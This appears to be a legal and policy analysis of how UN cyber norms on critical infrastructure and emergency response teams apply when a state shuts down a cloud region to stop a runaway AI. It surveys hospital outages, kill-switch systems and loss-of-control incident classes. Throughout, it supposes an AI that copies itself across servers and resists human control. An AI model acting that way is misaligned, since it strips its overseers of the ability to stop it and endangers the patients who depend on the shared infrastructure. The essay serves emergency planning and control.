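Singapore amended its Cybersecurity Act in 2024 to regulate major cloud and data-centre providers as "foundational digital infrastructure", a category separate from the "critical information infrastructure" that the act already covered. The label alone does not determine whether these providers count as critical infrastructure under norm (f). Singapore could still tell other governments that it regards both categories as critical for the purposes of the norm.

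China's 2021 regulations require the authorities for each sector to identify critical information infrastructure, taking into account how far its loss would affect other industries. That test suits a data centre used by hospitals. The authorities must notify the operator, but the regulations do not require them to publish the result. An acting state could quickly look up the British position, but to learn about a particular Chinese site it might have to ask the Chinese government, and it may not want to reveal which site it has in mind.

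### What American hospitals lost in the CrowdStrike failure

If the host has not designated the region as critical infrastructure, the argument depends on whether hospitals need the machines. The best-measured example of hospitals losing a shared supplier is from 19 July 2024, when the American security company CrowdStrike distributed a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world.

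*Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* estimates the outage's effect on American hospitals. The researchers used a system that scanned hospitals' internet addresses every two and a half hours to see which online services responded. They found disruption at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34 per cent. They used web pages and source code to work out what each of the 1,098 affected services did.

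Of those services, 239 related directly to patients, including health record portals, systems for viewing scans, and fetal monitoring. Another 169 helped run the hospital, such as staff rotas. More than half, 631, were irrelevant to care or impossible to identify. The median downtime was about five hours, close to the six-hour closure in the scenario.

If an address stops responding, the system behind it has probably failed, but these figures don't show whether hospital staff found a way round the problem. The researchers also had no data on whether patients came to harm. The American Hospital Association (2024) reported that day that effects varied widely. Some hospitals noticed little, others delayed or cancelled procedures or diverted patients, and some were affected indirectly because local emergency call centres were down.

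The more important limit for shared hosting is that CrowdStrike's software runs on individual computers, including those inside hospitals. The failure shows what happens when many hospitals lose the same supplier at once, but not how many of them rent machines in the same data centre. The researchers' method also has particular difficulty detecting services hosted in the cloud.

### Cloud outages that reached hospitals

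The Amazon outage of 20 October 2025 is closer to the scenario because the fault was in a cloud region in Northern Virginia. Digital Health News' *AWS outage causes disruption to patient care across NHS sites* (2025) quoted an anonymous digital chief at a British hospital trust, who said that at least ten National Health Service (NHS) sites had lost systems supplied by Oracle and gone back to paper. The digital chief thought that Oracle might not account for all of the trouble. One trust confirmed that the outage had affected it, while NHS England said that national services were working.

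Oracle ran some of its services on Amazon's cloud and some on its own. A hospital could therefore sign a contract with Oracle and depend on Amazon without knowing it. MedCity News (2026) describes this as common in health care, where many clinical tools run on cloud services "without the customer ever seeing that dependency". In an AI emergency, a hospital asked whether it used the region might wrongly say no because it didn't know about the dependency.

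The same outage affected American hospitals unevenly. Tufts Medicine in Boston had moved all its digital systems to Amazon's cloud. Becker's Hospital Review's *AWS outage disrupts Tufts Medicine; other health systems unaffected* reports that Tufts had slow systems and minor delays in laboratory results, but said clinical care was never compromised. Baptist Memorial in Memphis also kept its patient records on Amazon's cloud and reported no disruption. It may have used another region or had better backups. Either way, a list of a cloud provider's hospital customers would not show which ones a shutdown would hurt.

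The outage also lasted much longer than the original fault. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, traced the failure to the system that looks up the address of one of its databases, and had restored the address information by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time. But customers had trouble with its rented virtual servers from 11:48 the previous evening until 1:50 p.m., about fourteen hours. A government that plans to shut down a region for six hours should therefore expect some hospitals to be without their systems for longer.

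A larger failure followed in November 2026, when Microsoft's email, messaging and office software stopped working for users around the world. *Microsoft Outage Raises Questions Over UK Control of Critical Digital Infrastructure* (Breese, 2026) reports that almost all NHS trusts lost email. Some staff turned to paper records, and hospitals cancelled some operations, including caesareans. *UK pharmacies hit by Microsoft outage* (Marshall, 2026) reports that pharmacies could not use the NHS email system to reach doctors' practices. Losing email was enough to stop some surgery, even though email is not an obvious candidate for critical infrastructure.

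A minister told Parliament that emergency departments had stayed open during the Microsoft outage and that critical services had seen no major effects, though he admitted that a longer outage could have been more serious. A union official quoted in CR Hoy's *Caída de Microsoft causa “grave impacto” en servicio de salud británico* (2026) said the outage had seriously affected health care but thought that emergency treatment was safe. *NHS among UK services impacted by global Microsoft outage* (Lowden and Pye, 2026) reports that Northern Ireland buys its health technology separately and does not rely mainly on Microsoft.

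The two outages support the claim that losing a large cloud service impairs hospitals, sometimes in another country, which is enough to make norm (f) relevant. The severity depends on the hospital, and most seem able to keep emergency care going for a day or so. Neither outage cut off a whole group of neighbouring hospitals from patient records, laboratory systems and email at once, but closing the region in the scenario might.

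### The strikes on data centres in the Gulf

Iranian attacks put Amazon data centres out of service in March 2026. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that drones hit two sites in the United Arab Emirates on 1 March, causing fire and power cuts. A third site, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards, perhaps by a drone that landed nearby. The strikes took place in an armed conflict, so the law of war governed them and they set no precedent for a peacetime shutdown. They are relevant here only as evidence of what depends on data centres.

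People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps, and Amazon's sites there were still disrupted on 11 March. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) points out that military and civilian customers can use the same data centres, so an attack on one group's computing also cuts off the other.

The reports do not show that any hospital lost service. Moffet and Travers (2026) write in *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* that hospitals may rely on such sites to store patient data, but the failures they describe are at banks. Hospitals in the Emirates may have kept their systems elsewhere, or had problems that journalists did not hear about during the war. The strikes are therefore good evidence that essential services such as banking depend on shared hosting, but weak evidence that hospitals do.

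### Sites used only for AI training

Some data centres serve no hospitals. Clark and colleagues list AI data centres, which specialise in the computing needed to develop AI, as a separate type from the giant sites run by cloud companies and those that rent space to many customers. Training a model, which means adjusting it by running it on huge amounts of data, can occupy a site for weeks without serving anyone outside the company. Closing such a site to stop a runaway AI would not interrupt any patient's care.

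The host state would then have to rely on its own list of critical infrastructure. Britain's designation refers to data centres in general, and a large training site would easily pass the bill's ten-megawatt threshold. NIS2 would probably leave out a site that a developer ran only for itself. The host state could still object that a foreign government had violated its sovereignty or destroyed valuable work.

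Designation as critical infrastructure should carry less weight at a site like this, because the designation was made for the sake of hospitals and banks, and the site serves neither. The 2021 experts said critical infrastructure matters because of its place in a society's "vital functions, services and activities", and a half-trained model provides none of these.

A site's current use should matter more than its past use. The law of war contains a similar idea. Lawyers writing in Just Security argue that a data centre does not become a lawful target merely because someone once trained a military AI there; the military must be using it now or planning to. By analogy, a training site should have a hospital's protection if hospitals now rely on it, but not merely because it once hosted patient records.

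Hospitals may well come to rely on such sites. A finished model needs computing power to answer its users, and a company can move the same chips between training and answering. Lowden and Pye report that NHS England agreed in 2026 to give Microsoft's AI assistant, Copilot, to half a million clinicians and support staff. Users lost both Copilot and their email in the November outage. Breese does not link any cancelled operation to the loss of Copilot, so for now it looks more like a convenience than a necessity. That would change if a hospital could no longer read scans or write up patients' notes without AI.

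Hospitals and AI companies can also depend on the same supplier without sharing a building. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) lists OpenAI, police departments and governments among the users affected by the Microsoft failure. If the acting state disabled a shared network service to reach an AI developer, it could interrupt hospitals whose servers were elsewhere.

The hardest case is when the runaway AI is a copy of the model the hospitals use. Moving their records to another region would not help if the company had to withdraw the model everywhere. The hospitals would need another company's model, or staff who could do the work without one.

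### Published lists and maps of dependence

Governments could settle much of this before an emergency by saying publicly whether their critical infrastructure includes commercial data centres, cloud services and private AI training sites. The Global Mechanism would be a natural place to collect the answers, and states would not have to agree on a common definition, which proved contentious in the earlier talks. They could name categories without giving addresses, to let other governments know what to expect without helping an attacker.

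Finding out which hospitals depend on which machines would be harder. A useful map would trace each vital system from the hospital to its software supplier, the cloud region and any backup. The researchers who studied the CrowdStrike failure knew of no American body, public or private, that could check in near real time whether the country's health-care systems were online. Their scans could fill part of the gap but would miss many cloud-hosted systems. Hospitals would have to question their suppliers and test the answers by disconnecting a cloud region during an exercise.

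A complete map would be valuable to criminals, so governments would have to keep it confidential and share only what another state needs. The third state could tell the host which five hospitals use the region, what they run there and how long they need to switch to a backup.

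## Whether the wording covers unintended harm to hospitals

If the acting state also learns which hospitals use the region, it can't say afterwards that the outages were a surprise, but it can still say that it wanted to stop an AI and never meant to harm a hospital. This defence has some basis in the text of norm (f), which contains the word "intentionally". It matters only if the shutdown breaches an international obligation, because the norm does not cover lawful activity. The 2021 United Nations report has five paragraphs on norm (f) but does not define "intentionally", "impairs" or "knowingly support", and no government appears to have published its own definitions.

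### Whether "intentionally" applies to both verbs

The norm covers activity that "intentionally damages critical infrastructure or otherwise impairs the use and operation" of that infrastructure to serve the public. On a strict reading, "intentionally" applies only to "damages", because each verb has its own object and the adverb is not repeated before "impairs". The norm would then cover any impairment, even if unintended. On a permissive reading, "intentionally" applies to both verbs. The word "otherwise" suggests that damage is one way of impairing infrastructure and that the norm also covers other intentional ways.

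The summary of the 2015 United Nations report supports the permissive reading. It refers to activity that "intentionally damages or otherwise impairs the use and operation of critical infrastructure". Because the two verbs share an object, most readers will apply "intentionally" to both. The summary therefore helps clarify an ambiguity in the norm's full text without contradicting it. Translations are unlikely to help more, since the report was originally written in English.

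Other passages in the UN reports support both readings. In their chapter on threats, the 2015 experts counted attacks "targeted against" critical infrastructure among the most harmful, which implies deliberate harm. In 2021 they were concerned about malicious activity "affecting" health sector entities, and they warned that damage or impairment can have "cascading domestic, regional and global effects". Such effects often reach people the attacker did not have in mind. The experts evidently worried about side effects, but that does not mean the norm covers all of them.

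Unofficial explanations are no more consistent. Digital Watch's *UN Cyber Norm F* says states should refrain from activities that "could damage" critical infrastructure and does not mention intent. ICT4Peace (2019), in remarks prepared for the OEWG, described a prohibition on "targeting" critical infrastructure, which seems to require intent, but also worried that civilians would become "collateral damage". *Putting Cyber Norms in Practice* (Kerttunen and Tikk, 2021) suggests that governments carry out norm (f) by condemning malicious activity, following international law and being open about their military cyber capabilities. A government could do all three without knowing whether an accidental hospital outage would violate the norm.

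The strict reading is harsh because a state can violate norm (f) by accident. If a spy agency unlawfully broke into a foreign company's server and crashed a machine that also ran a clinic's records, it would violate the norm even if it didn't know the clinic existed. The permissive reading has a worse problem if intent means only the state's purpose, because a government could knowingly cut off all seventeen hospitals and say that none of them was its target.

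### Outages that the acting state foresees

Lawyers often use a broader idea of intent. Under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, a person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will happen in the ordinary course of events. A man who blows up an aircraft to collect the insurance on its cargo therefore intends to kill the passengers, even if he would rather they survived. Norm (f) applies to states and is not criminal law, but criminal law is an obvious place to look for the legal meaning of "intentionally". By this test, a government that closes the region knowing that hospitals depend on it intentionally impairs those hospitals.

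The acting state can reasonably object that the norm also uses the word "knowingly", so the experts could have written "knowingly damages" if knowledge were enough. But "knowingly" refers to what a state realises about an operation it supports, while "intentionally" refers to the operation's result. Diplomats negotiating by consensus also don't usually choose adverbs as carefully as criminal lawyers do.

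Foresight matters less if the host state has designated the region itself as critical infrastructure. The acting state then disables critical infrastructure intentionally, even though its motive is good. The argument mainly concerns cases where only the hospitals have protected status and the acting state is targeting something else.

If foreseen harm counts as intended, a government might prefer not to find out which hospitals use the region. It might also avoid warning them, because a warning would prove that it knew. But a warning gives a hospital time to switch to a backup and may prevent the impairment, which would be a better defence than ignorance. The 2021 experts recommended oversight of any activity that "may impact" foreign services, which should make it hard for officials to avoid asking who would be affected.

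The WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals across England in May 2017, but the harm to them was probably unintended. The ransomware spread automatically, and the health service did not believe it had been specifically targeted. Britain still blamed and condemned North Korean hackers, whom Kerttunen and Tikk identify as the Lazarus Group. This suggests that a government whose hospitals lose service will condemn the attackers without proof that they chose hospitals as targets. However, the condemnation does not settle the meaning of norm (f), and WannaCry was criminal from the start.

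Intent can still affect how the third state responds. Under norm (b), a state dealing with a cyber incident should consider all relevant information, including the "larger context" and the extent of the consequences. The 2021 experts added that this state should consult the other state involved. Without an explanation, the third state's officials will see only five hospitals failing at once, but if the acting state tells them within minutes that it is stopping a runaway AI, and shares evidence, they have a reason not to treat the outage as an attack.

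The most workable reading is that "intentionally" applies to both verbs and includes effects the state knows are practically certain. This reading would excuse the spy agency that crashed a clinic it didn't know about, but not a government that shut down a region full of hospitals it knew about. No government appears to have adopted this reading, and the text does not require it.

### Short and reversible outages

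A server that restarts with its data intact has probably not suffered damage in Milanovic and Schmitt's sense, but the norm also uses the word "impairs", which covers less serious effects. On the strict reading, a six-hour outage and a six-minute outage are both impairments, because the norm sets no minimum.

The permissive reading relies on paragraph 43 of the 2021 report, where the experts describe the human and economic harm that would follow if infrastructure were "significantly impaired or damaged". This wording suggests that they were not concerned with trivial interruptions, but they were explaining why the infrastructure matters and did not set a threshold.

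The end of norm (f) is more useful, because it refers to the use of infrastructure "to provide services to the public". If a hospital switches to its backup in two minutes and treats every patient on time, the interruption to its computers has hardly affected its service. If its system for matching blood to patients is down for an hour, surgeons may have to stop operating. Only the second outage should count as an impairment, even though the acting state could reverse both.

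### Requests to a cloud company

The acting state may prefer to ask the cloud provider to shut the system down. The norm may still apply, because it also covers activity that a state "knowingly" supports. On the strict reading, a state supports a shutdown by supplying server addresses, promising to cover the provider's losses or simply asking. On the permissive reading, the phrase refers to governments that help hackers, and asking a provider to enforce its terms of service is ordinary business.

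The permissive reading is stronger here, because the wording covers only activity contrary to the state's own obligations. A company that suspends a customer under its contract does not usually put any government in breach of international law. But if the company acts on a state's instructions, the International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility treat the shutdown as the state's own conduct. A request that the company is free to refuse is probably not an instruction, although the third state may doubt how free the company was if it depends on government contracts.

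What the government knew also matters. If it asks the provider to isolate 400 servers and an engineer shuts down the whole region by mistake, the government knowingly supported only the isolation. If the provider has explained that it can't isolate them and the government tells it to do whatever is necessary, the government can hardly claim it didn't know what would follow.

### Cutting the power or seizing the building

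Norm (f) covers only ICT activity, and the ordinary meaning of that term does not include cutting a power cable or seizing a building. If the acting state's agents did either, the norm would not apply, even if the same seventeen hospitals lost the same systems. There is a good case for ignoring the method when a host state closes a data centre on its own soil, but that case is about how the norm ought to work. A government accused of violating the norm abroad will rely on the ordinary meaning.

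This would not help the government much. Agents who seize a building in another country without its consent violate its sovereignty, and if armed, they may also breach the UN Charter's ban on the use of force. Britain's doubts about sovereignty in cyberspace would not help either, since they concern remote cyber operations.

If the agents cut the power by hacking the electricity company, they would be deliberately using ICTs to disable a power supply, and the experts give power generation as an example of critical infrastructure. Assuming the operation was unlawful, the norm would then cover it on either reading, even if no hospital lost service.

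### Four steps against the AI

The acting state has at least four options in the scenario, from suspending the AI's accounts to closing the region immediately. The table shows how norm (f) would apply to each option if it breached an international obligation. On the "strict" reading, the norm covers any impairment of a critical service, while on the "permissive" reading it covers only impairment that the acting state aimed to cause.

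| Step | Services lost | Strict reading | Permissive reading | What must be true for it to work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend the AI's accounts | Usually none, unless a hospital or its supplier uses one of the accounts | Violation only if a critical service suffers | No violation | The provider knows which accounts the AI is using |
| Isolate the 400 servers | Anything else running on them | Violation only if a critical service suffers | No violation through the hospitals | Engineers can find all 400 and know what else they run |
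| Close the region after moving the hospitals' systems | Every service that has not moved | No violation through the hospitals if the move succeeds, but other critical services may suffer | No violation, unless the host has designated the region | Another region has room, and there is time to move |
| Close the region at once | Everything, including the systems of all seventeen hospitals | Violation | No violation through the hospitals, but a violation if the host has designated the region | The AI is not running anywhere else |

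The AI may be using somebody else's account, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, so suspending that account could harm other people. If the runaway AI has taken over the account of a company that supplies laboratory software, suspending it could cut off several hospitals. The provider should check who normally uses the account before blocking it, and restrict only the AI's access if it can.

A state that isolates the AI's servers may foresee interrupting a hospital program without knowing whether that would harm patients. Suppose again that the hospitals use 500 of the 50,000 servers, and that each server can run programs for several customers. If the AI's 400 servers were chosen at random, about four would also carry hospital programs, and the chance that none did would be under 2 per cent. The state would almost certainly interrupt some hospital program, but it would not know which hospital's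 it was or whether it mattered. The program might be a staff newsletter, or a system with a second copy that takes over at once. Because harm to patients is far from certain, this should not count as intentional impairment, but the provider ought to look up those four servers first if it has even a few minutes.

Moving the hospitals' systems first protects patients better, but it takes time. If the slowest hospitals need three hours, an AI that doubles every two hours will have grown from 400 servers to about 1,130 by the time they finish. Other customers would be trying to move too, and the neighbouring region might run out of capacity. A bank or water company still in the original region when it shut down would lose service, and governments may regard banks and water companies as critical infrastructure.

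This step also can't be done secretly, because hospital staff have to switch systems and check that the new ones work, and the provider has to give them priority. An acting state that breaks into the region from abroad without telling anyone therefore gives up the safest way of closing it. In practice, it needs the provider's help, and probably the host state's.

Closing the region at once is the only step where the outcome for all seventeen hospitals clearly depends on which reading is used. If the acting state knows that the hospitals depend on the region, the reading based on foresight gives the same result as the strict one. If the state doesn't know who the customers are, the answer is less clear, although officials who close 50,000 servers without asking who uses them should expect some of those servers to be important.

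### How quickly a selective stop can work

AI companies can already stop their own systems selectively. OpenAI's *Control Room* (2026) describes a central system that tracks the work its models do across the company's research computers and stops a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to halt or pause the job. The Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026) explains that each job has an identifier and needs permission to keep using the model. When somebody orders a stop, the system refuses that job's next request, and other jobs can carry on.

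This is encouraging for the narrow steps, but it applies only to computers OpenAI runs and jobs it has connected to the system in advance. 凤凰网 reports that the company has separate arrangements for its public services. The system would not cover a runaway AI on servers rented in another company's cloud. The 35 seconds also start when somebody decides to stop the job. In a cross-border emergency, finding the AI and agreeing on what to do would probably take much longer than stopping it.

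A-Team Insight's *Why an AI ‘Kill Switch’ Is Harder Than It Sounds*, written for financial technology firms, also distinguishes stopping a program from closing a site. It describes a targeted shutdown as more proportionate but harder, because operators first need to know what is running, who owns it and which other services depend on it. Without that preparation, authorities may have to choose between leaving a dangerous system running and disabling unrelated services.

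### What emergency planners propose

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) divides such emergencies into three classes by how much infrastructure disruption they justify. Class 0 allows local measures, up to disrupting a single data centre. Class 1 includes shutting down groups of computers, cloud regions and networks. Class 2 allows a widespread emergency shutdown of infrastructure such as power and production, "accepting catastrophic collateral damage to prevent existential outcome". Gruetzemacher expects a Class 2 shutdown to disrupt medical, food and water supplies for billions of people, and would require very strong evidence and approval at the highest political level before one is ordered.

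In the scenario, suspending accounts is a Class 0 measure, as is isolating the servers if they are all in one data centre. Closing the region is Class 1. But the classes are based on disruption to infrastructure, so they are a poor guide to how many patients will be affected. Closing one data centre full of hospital records, a Class 0 measure, could do more harm than closing a region used for training AI. A government that used the classes would need to check separately for hospitals.

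The framework also gives reason to doubt that a closure could be limited to six hours. If an AI is deliberately resisting human control, Gruetzemacher would keep each measure in place until officials had verified that the threat was gone. That is sensible, since reopening too early could restart the emergency, but it means that nobody can promise the hospitals a reopening time, and a closure that is reversible in principle might last for days.

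For accidents, such as AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers that are easy to reset, like those that halt stock trading when prices fall sharply. If the breaker itself fails, it should disconnect the system. OpenAI similarly designed Control Room so that model output stops if Control Room goes down. This is a good rule for an AI job, but if the same breaker controlled a region that hospitals used, a fault in it could cut hospitals off from their records even when there was no runaway AI. The breaker should therefore control only the AI's servers.

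Gruetzemacher leaves the geopolitical consequences aside, but acknowledges that a response will require either coordination between countries or "unilateral violations of other nations' sovereignty". A government that adopted a Class 2 plan would have accepted the harm to hospitals in writing, so it would find it hard to claim later that it had not foreseen that harm.

*Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a study for the American research institute RAND, covers three even broader measures that the United States might be able to use alone and at short notice against an AI that had spread around the world. The first is to explode nuclear weapons in space, so that the electromagnetic pulse disables electronics on the ground. The second is to shut down the global internet, and the third is to release specialised AI tools to compete with the rogue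 system or remove it.

Vermeer found that none of the three options was likely to be reliable. Covering a tenth of the world's land with a strong enough pulse would take about 150 detonations, and other nuclear powers could mistake them for the start of a war. An internet shutdown would disrupt public safety and industrial systems and would probably still be incomplete. The AI tools are speculative and might also get out of control. Vermeer concluded that governments need to plan together before a crisis and, above all, to prevent one.

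Norm (f) fits these options badly. A nuclear explosion is not ICT activity, so the most destructive of the three options falls outside the norm's wording, although the law on the use of force would still apply. An internet shutdown carried out over the network is ICT activity, but on the permissive reading a government could claim that it was aiming only at the AI, even if thousands of hospitals lost their connections. This is a strong reason to read the norm as covering harm that a state knows it will cause.

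Vermeer did not study local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, but thought they would probably be better than a nuclear pulse if authorities could identify specific targets. Gruetzemacher likewise reserves the broadest measures for the most extreme cases. The two studies are not fully independent, because Gruetzemacher reviewed Vermeer's paper before publication and then built on it. Both still support starting with the 400 servers if engineers can find them.

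Gruetzemacher also wants governments to make essential services better able to survive a shutdown, giving priority to food, medicine supplies and power. Officials who know the harm will be manageable are more likely to act when they need to. A tested backup for hospitals therefore also makes it easier to justify shutting down the region.

### Guidance and tests

States could settle much of the argument about wording with one sentence of agreed guidance. Under it, impairment of critical infrastructure would count as intentional if the state meant to cause it or knew that its operation would almost certainly do so. A second sentence could clarify whether brief interruptions count when no patient misses treatment. The Global Mechanism could discuss both without reopening the norm.

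There are earlier efforts to build on. ICT4Peace and Leiden University began an open consultation on the norms in June 2016, and the UN's disarmament office published the resulting commentary in December 2017. The commentary collects contributors' views and is not an interpretation that governments agreed on. Canada has since worked with the CyberPeace Institute and others on updated guidance for the norms, including norm (f). A Canadian draft that defined "intentionally" would at least make other governments say whether they disagreed.

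States may find it hard to agree on a clear rule about foreseen harm, because it would apply beyond AI emergencies and restrict military and intelligence operations whose side effects governments can predict. Some states may prefer the present ambiguity. A government that wants to reassure its neighbours can publish its own interpretation without waiting for consensus.

Exercises for ministers can't test whether providers are technically able to isolate an AI without interrupting anyone else. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a RAND exercise in which participants played senior American officials responding to a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents and discussed what to recommend to the president. A provider would need a more practical drill, in which engineers try to isolate a harmless test program running on 400 servers in a working region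 without being told which ones.

The provider could measure how long the engineers took, how many of the 400 servers they missed and how many others they cut off by mistake. Even if the engineers found 95 per cent of a real AI's servers, twenty would remain, and the AI, doubling every two hours, would be back to 400 in less than nine hours. Hospitals should take part, since the provider may not notice that a laboratory has stopped receiving results.

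Drill results would also be evidence about intent. If a drill showed that engineers could isolate the AI in ten minutes without affecting a hospital, and a government that knew this shut down the whole region anyway, it would struggle to describe the outages as unintended.

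## What the protection of emergency response teams rules out

When a cloud region shuts down, a computer emergency response team in most countries does much of the work of warning hospitals, taking calls from other governments and finding out what has failed. A shutdown could therefore raise problems under norm (k), which protects these teams and limits how governments may use them.

### What the teams do

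Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute set up the first computer emergency response team in 1988. Dominioni and Hinkel's *Strengthening National CSIRT Cooperation* (2025) describes a national team as one that a government designates to coordinate the country's response to cyber incidents. The team manages serious incidents, issues early warnings and acts as the official contact for foreign teams. By their count, 96 per cent of European countries have a national team, but only 59 per cent of African countries and 43 per cent of those in Oceania do.

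In the scenario, the host state's team would tell the twelve hospitals what is about to fail and call the third state's team about the other five. If the third state has no team, its hospitals may learn of the shutdown only when their screens freeze.

Painter (2016), whose American drafts had included a norm on response teams, told the Senate that such "measures of self-restraint" could help prevent conflict. The 2015 experts did not explain norm (k), but elsewhere in their report they asked states to set up national teams and support cooperation between them. That cooperation depends on trust, because a team that reports a weakness to a foreign counterpart may be telling a rival where its country is exposed. The experts wrote in paragraph 65 of the 2021 report that harm to the teams can undermine trust and have "wider, often unforeseen consequences across sectors".

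### Whether norm (k) is stricter than norm (f)

Norm (f) covers only activity contrary to a state's obligations under international law, and it contains the word "intentionally". Norm (k) has neither limit. Someone who read norm (k) alone could conclude that harming a foreign team's systems is always a violation, even if the act is lawful or the harm is accidental.

Norm (k) lacks norm (f)'s reference to international law, but the general sentence preserving lawful action applies to all eleven norms, so the omission mainly affects which state has to make the legal argument. A government that invokes norm (f) has to explain which obligation the other state breached. Under norm (k), it can point to the harm to its team's systems, and the acting state then has to explain why its conduct was lawful. No court enforces either norm, but in a public dispute the state that has to give the explanation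 has the harder task.

The absence of "intentionally" may not matter much either, since "activity to harm" normally means activity whose purpose is harm. Johanna Weaver, a member of the group that produced the 2021 guidance, wrote in *Submission of Australia's independent expert* (2020) that the norm protects the teams from "malicious cyber activity", though she was giving her own view. The summary of the 2015 United Nations report is broader, recommending only that states "should not harm" the teams' information systems, which could include accidents. As with norm (f), the most workable reading covers harm that a state wants or knows is practically certain.

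Norm (k) is wider than norm (f) in one respect, because it refers to "activity" and not just "ICT activity". Taken literally, it also applies to agents who cut the power to a team's servers or seize the building. Weaver would disagree, because she thinks all the norms concern ICT activity that could threaten international peace.

Norm (k) protects only "authorized" teams, and governments decide which teams to authorise. It may not cover a cloud provider's own security staff, even though they would probably be the ones isolating the AI. In a submission compiled by DFAT, Australia's foreign ministry, the campaign group Global Partners Digital suggested that good practice should extend to unauthorised teams. The norm also protects only the teams of "another State". If the host state orders the shutdown, the norm does not protect that state's own team, but it does protect a third state's team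 that rents servers there.

Governments have not settled how much harm counts. In the same compilation, the Institute for International Cyber Stability asked states to specify the level of harm they meant, but the 2021 experts did not specify one.

### A shutdown that disables a response team

Suppose the host state's team runs its email, incident records and analysis tools on 20 of the region's 50,000 servers. If the AI's 400 servers were chosen at random, the chance that they include at least one of the team's is about 15 per cent. Losing one server might not matter. But if the acting state shuts down the region, the team loses all 20 at the same time as hospitals start calling it.

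If the acting state knew that the team was there and the shutdown is unlawful, the shutdown should count as a violation of norm (k). The state could reply that it was trying to stop an AI and had no wish to hinder the team, but that reply works only if "to harm" refers to purpose alone. If the state did not know about the team, its position is stronger, although it should probably have asked the provider or the host.

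Another possible argument, that a six-hour outage does no harm because the team gets its systems back intact, is weak. The experts' concern in paragraph 65 was the teams' "ability to carry out their functions", and a team that cannot read incoming reports for six hours may miss most of the emergency.

Norm (f) could apply as well. The 2015 group suggested that states consider classifying their response teams as critical infrastructure, and the 2021 experts noted in paragraph 66 that many states do. Weaver counts incident response and security advice among the "essential services to the public" that national teams provide. In a country that classifies its team this way, the outage could violate norm (f) even if every hospital kept working.

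Closing the region could also hurt the acting state. The host's team is probably its technical contact, so the state could lose touch with the people best able to tell it whether the AI is gone.

### Ordering a response team to carry out a shutdown

The acting state may want its own response team to disable the servers, because the team is used to handling harmful software at short notice. Norm (k) forbids this only if the operation is "malicious international activity". The operation is clearly international, so the dispute is again about whether "malicious" refers to motive or effect.

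There is a good case that using a response team to isolate a runaway AI is not malicious. Response teams regularly help to isolate harmful programs, and the reason for isolating a runaway AI is much the same as for isolating ransomware. Nobody involved wishes to do harm. If the host state consents, the team is helping another country with an incident. The 2015 experts encouraged that kind of help, including procedures for "expedited assistance".

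Without consent, the team would have to break into another country's computers and take control of them, which is what response teams exist to prevent. Patients might suffer, and foreign teams would see an intrusion whose motive they could not easily verify. The norm's history gives this view some support. Lawfare's *Secretary Of State John Kerry On “An Open and Secure Internet”* quotes the principle in Kerry's 2015 speech that no country should "allow its own teams to cause harm". That version covers harm whatever the motive. The experts may have written "malicious" to narrow the American idea, or they may have thought the two wordings meant much the same.

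On the wording alone, the acting state has the better argument if its purpose is genuine and it takes care to spare the hospitals. A team that shut down the whole region when it could have isolated just 400 servers would be much harder to defend, because such disregard for patients comes close to malice.

Even a shutdown that does not violate norm (k) could damage the trust that the norm is meant to protect. In the 2021 United Nations report, experts stressed the importance of avoiding "politicization" of response teams and respecting their independence. Dominioni and Hinkel, who gathered evidence from twelve national teams, describe lack of trust as a systemic problem and name close ties to the defence sector as one possible cause. They also found that a government may hold back from technical cooperation with countries whose foreign policy it dislikes. If the acting state's team breaks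 into one neighbour's data centre, other neighbours may stop telling that team about weaknesses in their own.

The team could also assist without touching a server, by passing the AI's network addresses to a military unit. This is probably not a violation unless the military operation is itself malicious. But if the host's team had supplied those addresses in confidence when asking for help to protect hospitals, it would have little reason to share information again after seeing them used as military targets.

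### The FIRST code of ethics

Response teams also have professional rules. Their global association, the Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams (FIRST), included teams from 539 organisations when it launched a code of ethics with twelve duties, according to Dark Reading's *FIRST Announces Cyber-Response Ethical Guidelines* (2020). In a version dated December 2019, FIRST (2019) asks team members to act "only on systems that they are authorized to access", to avoid causing additional harm, and to respect the jurisdictional boundaries and legal rights of everyone involved in an incident.

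An order to break into the region would conflict with these duties. A minister at home can authorise the team under domestic law, but neither the host state nor the provider has given it permission to use the servers. Passing on the host's confidential data would also conflict with the members' duty to respect requests for confidentiality whenever possible. Members should also rely on verifiable facts and identify any hypothesis as one, so if the team only suspects which 400 servers the AI occupies, it should tell the minister that.

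Members may depart from these duties for valid reasons after weighing the consequences, and FIRST treats the public good as the primary consideration. When duties conflict, members should normally choose the course that infringes the code least. If outside pressure makes that impossible, FIRST advises them to note the dilemma and proceed, "possibly under protest". An engineer convinced that the AI was about to kill people could probably carry out the order without abandoning the code.

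FIRST has no authority over governments, but the 2021 experts gave its code some indirect weight. In paragraph 67 of their report, they suggested that states respect the "ethical principles" that guide response teams and publicly promise not to use the teams for malicious international activity. A government that made this promise would find it awkward to send its team into a foreign data centre, even for a good reason.

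### Separate systems and separate jobs

Each team should find out where its own systems run, including those it buys through a software supplier. It can then ask its cloud provider to leave those servers until last in a shutdown.

Sharing the location of protected systems more widely is risky. In their submission to DFAT, the International Committee of the Red Cross and the Australian Red Cross suggested that states consider a "digital watermark" to identify these systems in wartime. They acknowledged that the watermark could help law-abiding forces avoid the systems but could also reveal them to adversaries and criminals. A runaway AI might also copy the watermark onto the servers it occupies. It would be safer for the provider to keep a confidential list of protected systems outside the region, where the AI cannot alter it.

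The team should also host its emergency email, telephone service and contact lists outside the region, preferably with another provider. Norm (g) cites a General Assembly resolution that, as quoted by Weaver, recommends crisis communication networks, tested to ensure they stay "secure and stable in emergency situations". The team could test its own arrangements by disconnecting its accounts in the region for an hour and trying to reach all seventeen hospitals and its foreign counterparts. A printed list of telephone numbers would also help.

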